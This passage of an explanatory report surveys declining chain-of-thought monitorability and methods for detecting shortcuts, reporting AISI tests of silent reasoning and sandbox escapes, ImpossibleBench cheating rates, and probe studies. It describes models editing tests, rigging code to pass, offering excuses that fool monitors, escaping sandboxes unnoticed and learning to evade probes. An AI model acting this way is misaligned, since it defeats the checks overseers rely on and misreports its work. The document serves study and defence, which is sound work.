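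AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. AISI had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible later in long runs. The service through which AISI used Astra also left out up to 80% of the reasoning summaries in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitors, but it hadn't tested whether Astra does evade them.

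### Measuring silent thinking in human minutes

AISI also measured Astra's no-CoT ability by comparing the model with people. Researchers collect problems, estimate how long a person needs for each, and make the model answer immediately. The result is a 50% time horizon like METR's, except that METR lets the model reason and use tools. A no-CoT horizon of 30 minutes means that the model correctly answers about half of the problems that take a person 30 minutes, though the model itself answers almost at once.

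Researchers fit the results with a curve that can be written as *p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*). Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance is one half), and *k* determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer.

In September, AISI estimated a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI's estimate for Astra was about 40 minutes by December, and no earlier model had exceeded about 6. Both Astra estimates are for the same model, so the increase probably reflects a difference in method or conditions.

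AISI cautioned that contamination might have inflated the September figure. If the problems or close variants were in Astra's training data, the model might have reproduced memorised answers instead of working them out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by another group, provides a useful check because it covers many kinds of task, from mathematics and chess to recognising sabotage. It reports results on 31 tests with short answers and six with longer ones.

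Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, and too few problems were long enough to show where it starts to fail. The fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours on the short-answer tests, with a confidence interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests with problems lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. They also tried leaving out every test on which Astra's performance didn't vary.

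| Estimate | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, September, mathematics | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30.9 minutes |
| AISI, December, mathematics | At most about 6 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Independent, short-answer tests as they stand | 3.0 minutes (GPT-5.5) | 2.5 hours |
| Independent, with ten imaginary long tests | Not calculated | 19 minutes (8 minutes to 1 hour) |
| Independent, without tests where results didn't vary | Not calculated | 9 minutes |

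The researchers settled on a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes, which fits AISI's figures. A commenter objected that the imaginary tests have no basis in the data, since the fitted curve predicts some success on them. The researchers replied that Astra still fails many short puzzles, so it would very likely fail problems that take people days. That seems right, but the estimate depends on how many imaginary tests they add. It is 43 minutes with three tests, lasting 4, 8 and 16 hours.

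One of their side experiments is also relevant to contamination. They put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, which gave Astra more tokens to process but no useful information. Its accuracy rose from 77% to about 89%. A memorised answer shouldn't become easier to recall after a list of numbers, so Astra was probably calculating at least some of the answers. Filler text had not helped the model Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023.

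The 50% horizon overstates what Astra can do reliably. With the imaginary tests included, its 80% horizon is about a minute and a half. On the same curve, Astra would get about 84% of one-minute problems right, 59% of ten-minute problems and 34% of one-hour problems. Its ability also varies widely between tasks. Astra followed chains of up to ten linked facts perfectly, but got only 31% of the sudoku questions right.

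Another commenter thought that even four minutes was plenty of time for a person to consider escaping and choose a harmless-looking way to investigate it, and that a model could repeat such thoughts throughout a long task. Someone replied that 15 to 60 minutes still isn't enough to evade good monitors or plan an ambitious project if companies are reasonably competent and the measured ability is genuine, but doubted both conditions.

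The increase matters more for shortcuts that used to require a written plan than for ordinary shortcuts, which models could already take without writing about them. The necessity argument gave readers the most reason to trust a clean trace when a shortcut required a written plan.

### AISI's report of 2 December

The December report covers newer models and a monitor that reads only actions. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it does not name.

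凤凰网 adds that Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, and that AISI left those runs out of that calculation. With them included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. This figure is closer to how often the model would do this when told to, while the higher one, which excludes refusals, is a better measure of its ability. AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

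This complicates OpenAI's encouraging result about actions. Astra's higher action-only scores were averaged over many tests, including several where the relevant evidence was in the final answer. AISI's result concerns a different model and one dangerous act that can take few steps. Action logs may therefore be getting more informative about some behaviour and less informative about the quickest escapes.

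AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It measured this only when models were explicitly told to do it, and gives no figure for ordinary use. Models also increasingly took account of observers. In 96% of runs in one evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, so the decline isn't confined to OpenAI.

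AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

### Four explanations

Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 position paper who is now at OpenAI, attributes Astra's decline to a jump in general intelligence rather than to a new architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI's earlier experiment with models of different sizes fits his view, since the larger ones were harder to monitor at the same level of performance. The longer trend fits it too. According to MATS, a research training programme, *Think Fast* found that the no-CoT horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every year for six years.

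The main objection is the size of the jump. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes between one OpenAI model and the next is about three doublings, or three years of progress at the earlier rate. The median forecast in *Think Fast* was more than 7 minutes by 2028 and more than 25 by 2030. But if the lowest independent estimate of about 9 minutes is right, Astra is only about a doubling and a half beyond GPT-5.5, and the case that something besides capability must be involved is much weaker. That case is easier to make from controllability, which rose in Astra although reinforcement learning had reduced it in OpenAI's March study, but that study covered only one small model.

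Others suspect recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. This lets the model take more steps in sequence without writing them down. Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI says this has had little effect on monitorability.

The independent tests give this explanation some support. Some of Astra's largest gains over GPT-5.5 were on tasks that require sequential steps. Its accuracy rose from 44% to 100% on causal reasoning and from 63% to 100% on chains of linked facts. But sudoku also requires sequential steps, and Astra's accuracy on it rose only from 25% to 31%. More layers, or better use of the same layers, could also produce similar gains. Separating these effects would require comparing models that differ only in whether they repeat layers, and only OpenAI can do that for Astra.

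Training pressure is a third possibility. OpenAI denies applying any directly to the reasoning, but indirect pressure is harder to exclude. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledges that reasoning now alternates with messages to people, messages to other AIs and tool calls. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to separate them from the reasoning it wants to leave alone. Astra's control over its reasoning also reportedly grew during training, which suggests that something in the process favoured it.

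Astra's results are weaker on tests where a candid trace could be incriminating, including those on destructive actions and secret side tasks. A model that had learned to avoid incriminating text would produce that pattern. The test with patients' opinions fits this explanation less well. Astra's reasoning often left out the patient's influence, but its final answers mentioned it more often than Sol's did. If the reasoning had left out that influence to hide it from the user, the final answers would probably not have mentioned it so often.

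The fourth explanation is that models learn about monitors from their training data. Papers, news reports and online arguments about reading chains of thought have accumulated since 2023, and a model trained on them could learn that its reasoning may be read and what readers look for. Gemini 4 Argon's remark about evaluators and Astra's shorter reasoning under observation are consistent with this. But knowing about monitors doesn't enable a model to solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, so this can't explain the longer no-CoT horizon. Sol was presumably trained on much of the same material, yet it didn't shorten its reasoning under observation. A developer could test this explanation by training one model with these documents and another without them, then comparing the two.

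More than one of these explanations may be true, and they call for different remedies. A developer can stop repeating layers or remove a source of training pressure, though either step would have drawbacks. If capability alone is responsible, those steps won't help much, and developers will need other ways to oversee their models or will have to slow down.

### What should follow

Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought, its primary bet for checking whether alignment training works, is "progressively diminishing". He doesn't think the problem is necessarily insurmountable. He hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will help, and that monitors that also read a model's activations can make up for some of the loss. OpenAI is looking into whether it can undo the rise in controllability in later models.

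He also says that OpenAI will on its own withhold further scaling "as needed", and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He doesn't name a monitorability score or any other limit at which OpenAI would stop, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the company has kept this commitment. He wants widely mandated safety requirements, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

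TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports a sharper reaction from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Other critics accused OpenAI of sacrificing readable reasoning to stay competitive. Pachocki answered that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His worry is reasonable if rivals come to believe that OpenAI gained an advantage by giving up readable reasoning, since they might then do the same. But it doesn't address Greenblatt's concern about silent problem-solving, which applies whatever the cause.

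Greenblatt and Pachocki both signed the 2025 paper that asked developers to weigh monitorability when deciding whether to release a model. That decision now involves models that may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI gave more weight to the improvement in behaviour, but its evidence for that improvement comes partly from monitoring.

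Developers might train models to be easier to oversee. *Loss of oversight*, a LessWrong post summarizing AISI's May report, says most methods for doing this are at an early stage, but many of the experts felt they could become central to oversight as models need written reasoning less. The experts disagreed about whether the training would carry over to real use, because a model might behave as its trainers want only during training.

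Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, according to TNW. The report has to cover evaluations, safeguards and the findings of external evaluators, with five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the whole code. The samples let the AI Office examine some of the evidence itself, but they won't reveal much about a model that has stopped writing down its reasoning. As TNW describes them, these reporting duties don't set a minimum level of monitorability.

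Legal scholars have also raised concerns about accountability. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warned that agents able to do an expert's computer work could also do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and argued for designing agents to obey the law. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, November 2026) argued that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that making systems more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise them. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, its examples include OpenAI agents attacking the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents sending a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini breaking out of a test environment and hacking several companies.

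Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended. If courts or regulators ask similar questions about an agent, its reasoning may be the most direct evidence. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on reasoning and messages to explain it. A company could still be liable for weak safeguards without proof of what its agent was trying to do. But with only an action log, an investigator would find it harder to show whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them, and therefore which safeguard had failed.

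## From late 2025: evidence of effort beyond what the model writes

As models write down less of their reasoning, evaluators need signs of effort that don't depend on what a model writes. Researchers have tried interrupting a run to see how much of the reasoning the model needed, setting tasks that can't be passed without cheating, and reading the model's activations. These methods often find shortcuts that a text monitor misses, but most of the evidence comes from small models and from loopholes that the researchers planted.

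### Cutting the reasoning short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a test based on the idea that taking a shortcut is usually less work than doing the task. The test cuts a model's reasoning at successive points, makes the model answer immediately from what remains, and checks whether the answer earns the reward. A model solving a hard problem should need most of its reasoning first, while one that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward almost immediately, however careful the rest of its reasoning looks. Lanham and colleagues also cut reasoning short in 2023, but they checked whether the answer changed, whereas TRACE checks whether it earns the reward and scores each run separately.

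For mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues sample five answers at each point where they cut off the reasoning and record the share that earn the reward. They plot this share against the percentage of the reasoning kept, and the area under the curve is the TRACE score. The runs in this table are invented.

| Run | 0% kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
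| Honest, hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Shortcut, hard problem | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Honest, easy problem | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

To get the area, average each pair of neighbouring values, multiply by the 0.2 between cuts, and add the results. For the first run, this gives 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.26. Wang and colleagues flag a run if its score is higher than the model's average before reinforcement learning, when they assume it wasn't yet cheating. With a threshold of 0.4, the test would correctly pass the first run and flag the second, but it would wrongly flag the third, which is honest.

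To test the method, the researchers trained small open models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics set-up, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative number. One programming prompt included a solution the model was not supposed to use, and one programming scorer accepted any program containing the word "else". The researchers counted a run as cheating if it failed after they replaced the planted answer or solution with a wrong one, or fixed the scorer.

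The models' reasoning often looked like ordinary work. In a problem about a horse that earns carrots on a chessboard, one model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then concluded that the answer was 0, the number in front of the question. Another solved a problem normally, then put a minus sign before its answer. That trace contained little for a text monitor to flag, but when the model was forced to answer before finishing its reasoning, its answers were negative from early on.

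In mathematics, TRACE's F1 score was more than 65% higher than that of the best text monitor, a 72-billion-parameter model. In programming, it was more than 30% higher than that of a 32-billion-parameter monitor. TRACE also did much better at detecting cheating within the runs of a single model, some with a leaked answer and some without. In mathematics, its F1 came close to 1.0, while the text monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE held at about 0.6, while the text monitor stayed below 0.1.

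Text monitors did better when exploiting the loophole took some work. When the leaked answer was "3x3+3" instead of 12, for example, models wrote out the calculation, and the large monitor could catch the shortcut. The two methods therefore complement each other, since truncation is most useful for effortless shortcuts that leave no trace in the text.

The scores can also help developers find a loophole they don't know about. Wang and colleagues sorted runs into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model identified the leaked problem numbers, but not when they sorted the runs by the text monitor's verdicts instead.

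### Honest work that looks like a shortcut

TRACE measures how much of its written reasoning a model needed, and a strong model may need very little even when it isn't cheating. Wang and colleagues warn that the method isn't suited to problems a model can solve in a single pass, or to multiple-choice questions, where it can guess. GPT-6 Astra can solve many competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, so it would get high TRACE scores on them even with no loophole present. As models get better at solving problems this way, TRACE will work on fewer tasks.

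A model can also raise its score by overthinking, or writing far more than an easy problem requires. Conversely, if the model was already cheating before training, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss cases. TRACE also needs some reasoning to cut. One small model learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any, so neither TRACE nor a text monitor could assess it. The runs in which Yan and Hewitt's models wrote little more than "Output code" would cause the same problem.

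Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, developed a version that doesn't require knowing which answers earn the reward. It compares each forced answer with the model's own final answer and finds the first point at which at least four out of five match. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 school mathematics problems, once normally and once with the correct answer as a hint. The median run reached that point 73% of the way through its reasoning without the hint and 3% with it. The run without the hint reached it later in 43 of the 50 pairs.

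Comparing two runs of the same problem prevents differences in difficulty from distorting the result, but the evaluator must first find the suspected shortcut and remove it. Some easy problems also produced early commitment in both runs. Shen and colleagues recommend using the measure to choose which traces to examine more closely, rather than as proof of cheating.

Both tests take a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and sampled five answers each time, so a 600-token trace needs about 100 extra answers. An agent's trace can be thousands of times longer. Long tasks also rarely end in a short answer that the model could give early. Wang and colleagues suggest asking the model to wrap up its reasoning instead, and treating a quick finish as a sign of low effort, but they haven't tested this.

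### Tasks that only a shortcut can pass

Evaluators can avoid measuring effort by setting a task where honest work leads to failure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made such tasks from two existing sets of programming problems, using Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 3 where the correct count is 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. The prompt told agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent that passes has broken its instructions.

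This is a firmer basis for a label than the length limits in OpenAI's impossible tasks, which an unexpectedly short program could satisfy honestly. It still depends on the altered tests being contradictory. For the tasks based on real software repositories, Zhong and colleagues removed any altered test that the original solution or an empty edit could pass. This removed 8.8% of the one-off set and 3.4% of the conflicting set. They couldn't run this check on the smaller, single-file problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

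The table shows how often three models cheated on the conflicting versions. The middle column gives the rates when agents could also hand the task back to a person.

| Model | Repository tasks | Repository tasks, with the option to hand back | Single-file tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | 1% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Much smaller reduction | Not stated |

GPT-5 cheated even more often, on 76% of tasks, in the one-off repository set. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The wording of the prompt had a large effect. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting single-file tasks under a looser prompt, compared with the 1% in the table. Models also cheated more often on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the pattern.

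Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including code that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer accordingly. Making the tests read-only prevented the edits but not the other tricks.

Because Zhong and colleagues knew that every successful run involved cheating, they could measure a monitor's recall directly. Monitors based on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on single-file tasks. On repository tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In the earlier invented example, 10% of runs contained a shortcut and the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of the others. An unflagged run in that example would have a 1.4% chance of containing a shortcut if recall were 88%, and a chance of more than 6% if recall were 42%.

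Zhong and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms as cleanly. The monitors also flagged some runs on the original, solvable tasks, but most of the flagged runs the researchers inspected turned out to involve cheating too.

In some of the runs that the monitor missed, the agent gave a plausible excuse. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop software from relying on outdated setting names. The altered test expected the outdated name to take priority, so the model wrote code that did this and described it as "backward compatibility", which the monitor accepted. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Passing the altered test therefore proves that an agent broke its instructions, but not that it meant to.

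The rates also measure what agents do when honest work can't succeed, not how many of their ordinary successes are shortcuts, since an agent can succeed honestly on a solvable task. An agent that recognises a contradictory test as a trap might also behave better there than in ordinary use.

### Reading the activations

Researchers can use probes to look for a shortcut in the model's activations. The simplest kind calculates a score *u* = *w*·*h* + *b* at each token, where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* gives each of them a weight, and *b* is a constant. Researchers collect activations from runs with one of two known labels and adjust *w* and *b* until the two groups get different scores. What the probe detects depends on those labels.

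In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (March 2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, and labelled each run by the copy that produced it. They then re-expressed the activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and trained a classifier on those features to tell the two copies apart. The monitor averages the classifier's estimates over the response and the last four layers, and flags the run if the average is at least 0.5.

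To test whether the method transferred, they applied it to copies trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data. No data from these copies had been used to train the classifier. They compared the classifier's results with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers.

| Share of reward-hacking examples in training | F1, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.84 to 0.87 |
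| 50% | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 100% | 0.78 to 0.96 |

These are good scores, but the mixtures came from the same two datasets, so the scores don't show that the monitor would work on a new kind of task. Wilhelm and colleagues also don't report a separate false-positive rate, which a developer would need to estimate the number of false alarms.

When the models wrote out their reasoning, the signal was strongest early on in the Llama model and then faded, while in the Qwen model it grew towards the end. A developer therefore couldn't rely on checking only the start of each trace.

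In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled what the agent did in each of 173,561 runs. Qwen3-8B wrote programs, revised them after seeing test results, and in some cases could edit the tests. GPT-5.4 judged most of the runs and labelled an attempted shortcut as such even if it failed. A person who checked 305 of the labels, with help from a language model, agreed with 97% of them.

Probes detected attempted cheating much better when failed attempts were also labelled as cheating in training. Where agents could edit the tests, probes trained to recognise only successful cheating ranked attempted shortcuts as more suspicious than honest runs between 13% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some did worse than guessing because they had learned from failed cheats labelled as innocent. Probes trained with attempts labelled correctly ranked them as more suspicious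 between 96% and nearly 100% of the time.

The best version that doesn't need an extra pass through the model combines the activations with simple features of the finished code and tests. On 315 problems it hadn't seen in training, it caught 99% of shortcuts with a 1% false-positive rate. If one run in ten contained a shortcut and these rates held, about 0.1% of unflagged runs would contain one.

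| Monitor | Chance of ranking a shortcut above an honest run | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge | 78.5% | 1,140 | 36 ms |
| Features of the finished files | 98.5% | 0 | 1 ms |
| Activations | 98.7% | 0 | 3 ms |
| Activations and file features | 99.7% | 0 | 8 ms |

The second row weakens the case for activations in this setting, because a classifier given only the files did almost as well. Where agents could edit the tests, 98% of the shortcuts involved changing them, which anyone can see in an action log. Activations helped more when agents couldn't edit the tests, and they can provide a warning while the agent is still writing. But Jiang and colleagues haven't shown that the warning comes before the shortcut.

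The prompts also told the agent to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", so it may have cheated more blatantly than it would in ordinary use. The test problems were new, but they were the same kind of programming exercise, and most of the results come from one small model. A developer would need to train a new probe for each model, since activations differ between models.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested probes on models whose reasoning had become misleading. It reproduced Baker and colleagues' result in open models by rewarding the models for both completing programming tasks and satisfying a monitor. The models could succeed honestly in one set of tasks but could earn the reward only by cheating in the other. Probes on the activations behind the misleading reasoning still had high recall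 after the text monitor had failed.

This is the most relevant of these results for a clean trace, because it suggests that training can remove the evidence from the text while leaving it in the activations. But high recall is useful only if false alarms are also rare. And because the experiment penalized the text, it doesn't show what would happen if training penalized the activations.

### Training against a probe

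In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues tested that in a coding environment where models naturally learned to write the expected test results into their programs. They made a deception probe part of the reward. Some models remained honest, while others learned to deceive without triggering the probe, through changes in either their activations or their text.

Jiang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they included their own monitor's score in the reward. An agent received 1 for passing the visible tests, minus *λ* times the monitor's suspicion score (from 0 to 1). With *λ* at 0.5, a cheat that the monitor is certain about still gets 0.5, more than the 0 for an honest failure, and the penalty barely reduced cheating in the main experiment. With *λ* at 2 or 10, a detected cheat gets less than an honest failure, and cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions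 to 1–5%. Honest solutions that also passed a hidden set of tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%.

The monitor remained accurate, but training lasted at most 360 steps and involved only one small model. A detector based on the words in the code failed under the same kind of training. By step 240, 46% of the passing solutions in training were cheats again, and the detector missed nearly all of them. The activation monitor, which wasn't part of that reward, still flagged 96% of them. A developer that trains against one detector would therefore benefit from keeping a different one out of training.

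### What the methods need and what they can reach

The methods require very different access to the model. An outside evaluator can run impossible tasks on any model that accepts prompts, because the test results provide the evidence. Truncation requires the raw reasoning and a way to restart the model partway through it. Probes require the activations, which usually only the developer can see unless the model is open.

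| Method | Main cost | Shortcuts | Underperformance | Hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace | Another model reads each run | If the model writes about them | If the model writes about it | If the model writes about them |
| Truncation | Many extra answers per run | On hard tasks with short answers | Untested | No |
| Impossible tasks | Building and checking the tasks | Cheating on tests | No | No |
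| Probes | Labelled runs for each model, then milliseconds per run | The kinds in the training data | Mixed results | Little evidence |

TRACE can't detect sandbagging as it stands, because a model that fails on purpose doesn't earn the reward. A variant might force answers at several points in the reasoning and look for ones that start out correct but end up wrong. However, if the model's reason for failing is already in the prompt, the early answers might be wrong too. Impossible tasks can't help, since an honest agent and a sandbagging one would both fail. In AISI's auditing game, probes for dishonesty flagged one sandbagging model but also reacted to a harmless one. Retraining gave the team much better evidence.

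The most promising way to detect hidden aims is to use a probe for deception in general. The *Obfuscation Atlas* trains its probe on simple exchanges in which a model makes a true or false statement, such as that the sky is blue or that it is green, and is then asked whether it answered truthfully. The reply is always "Yes", and the probe uses the activations at that word. The question serves only to produce those activations, so the model doesn't have to confess.

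Such a probe could detect an unfamiliar kind of lie, but an agent can pursue a hidden aim without saying anything false. The agent that moves a company's files correctly and also creates an extra administrator account might never be asked about the account. The action log would still show the command that created it.
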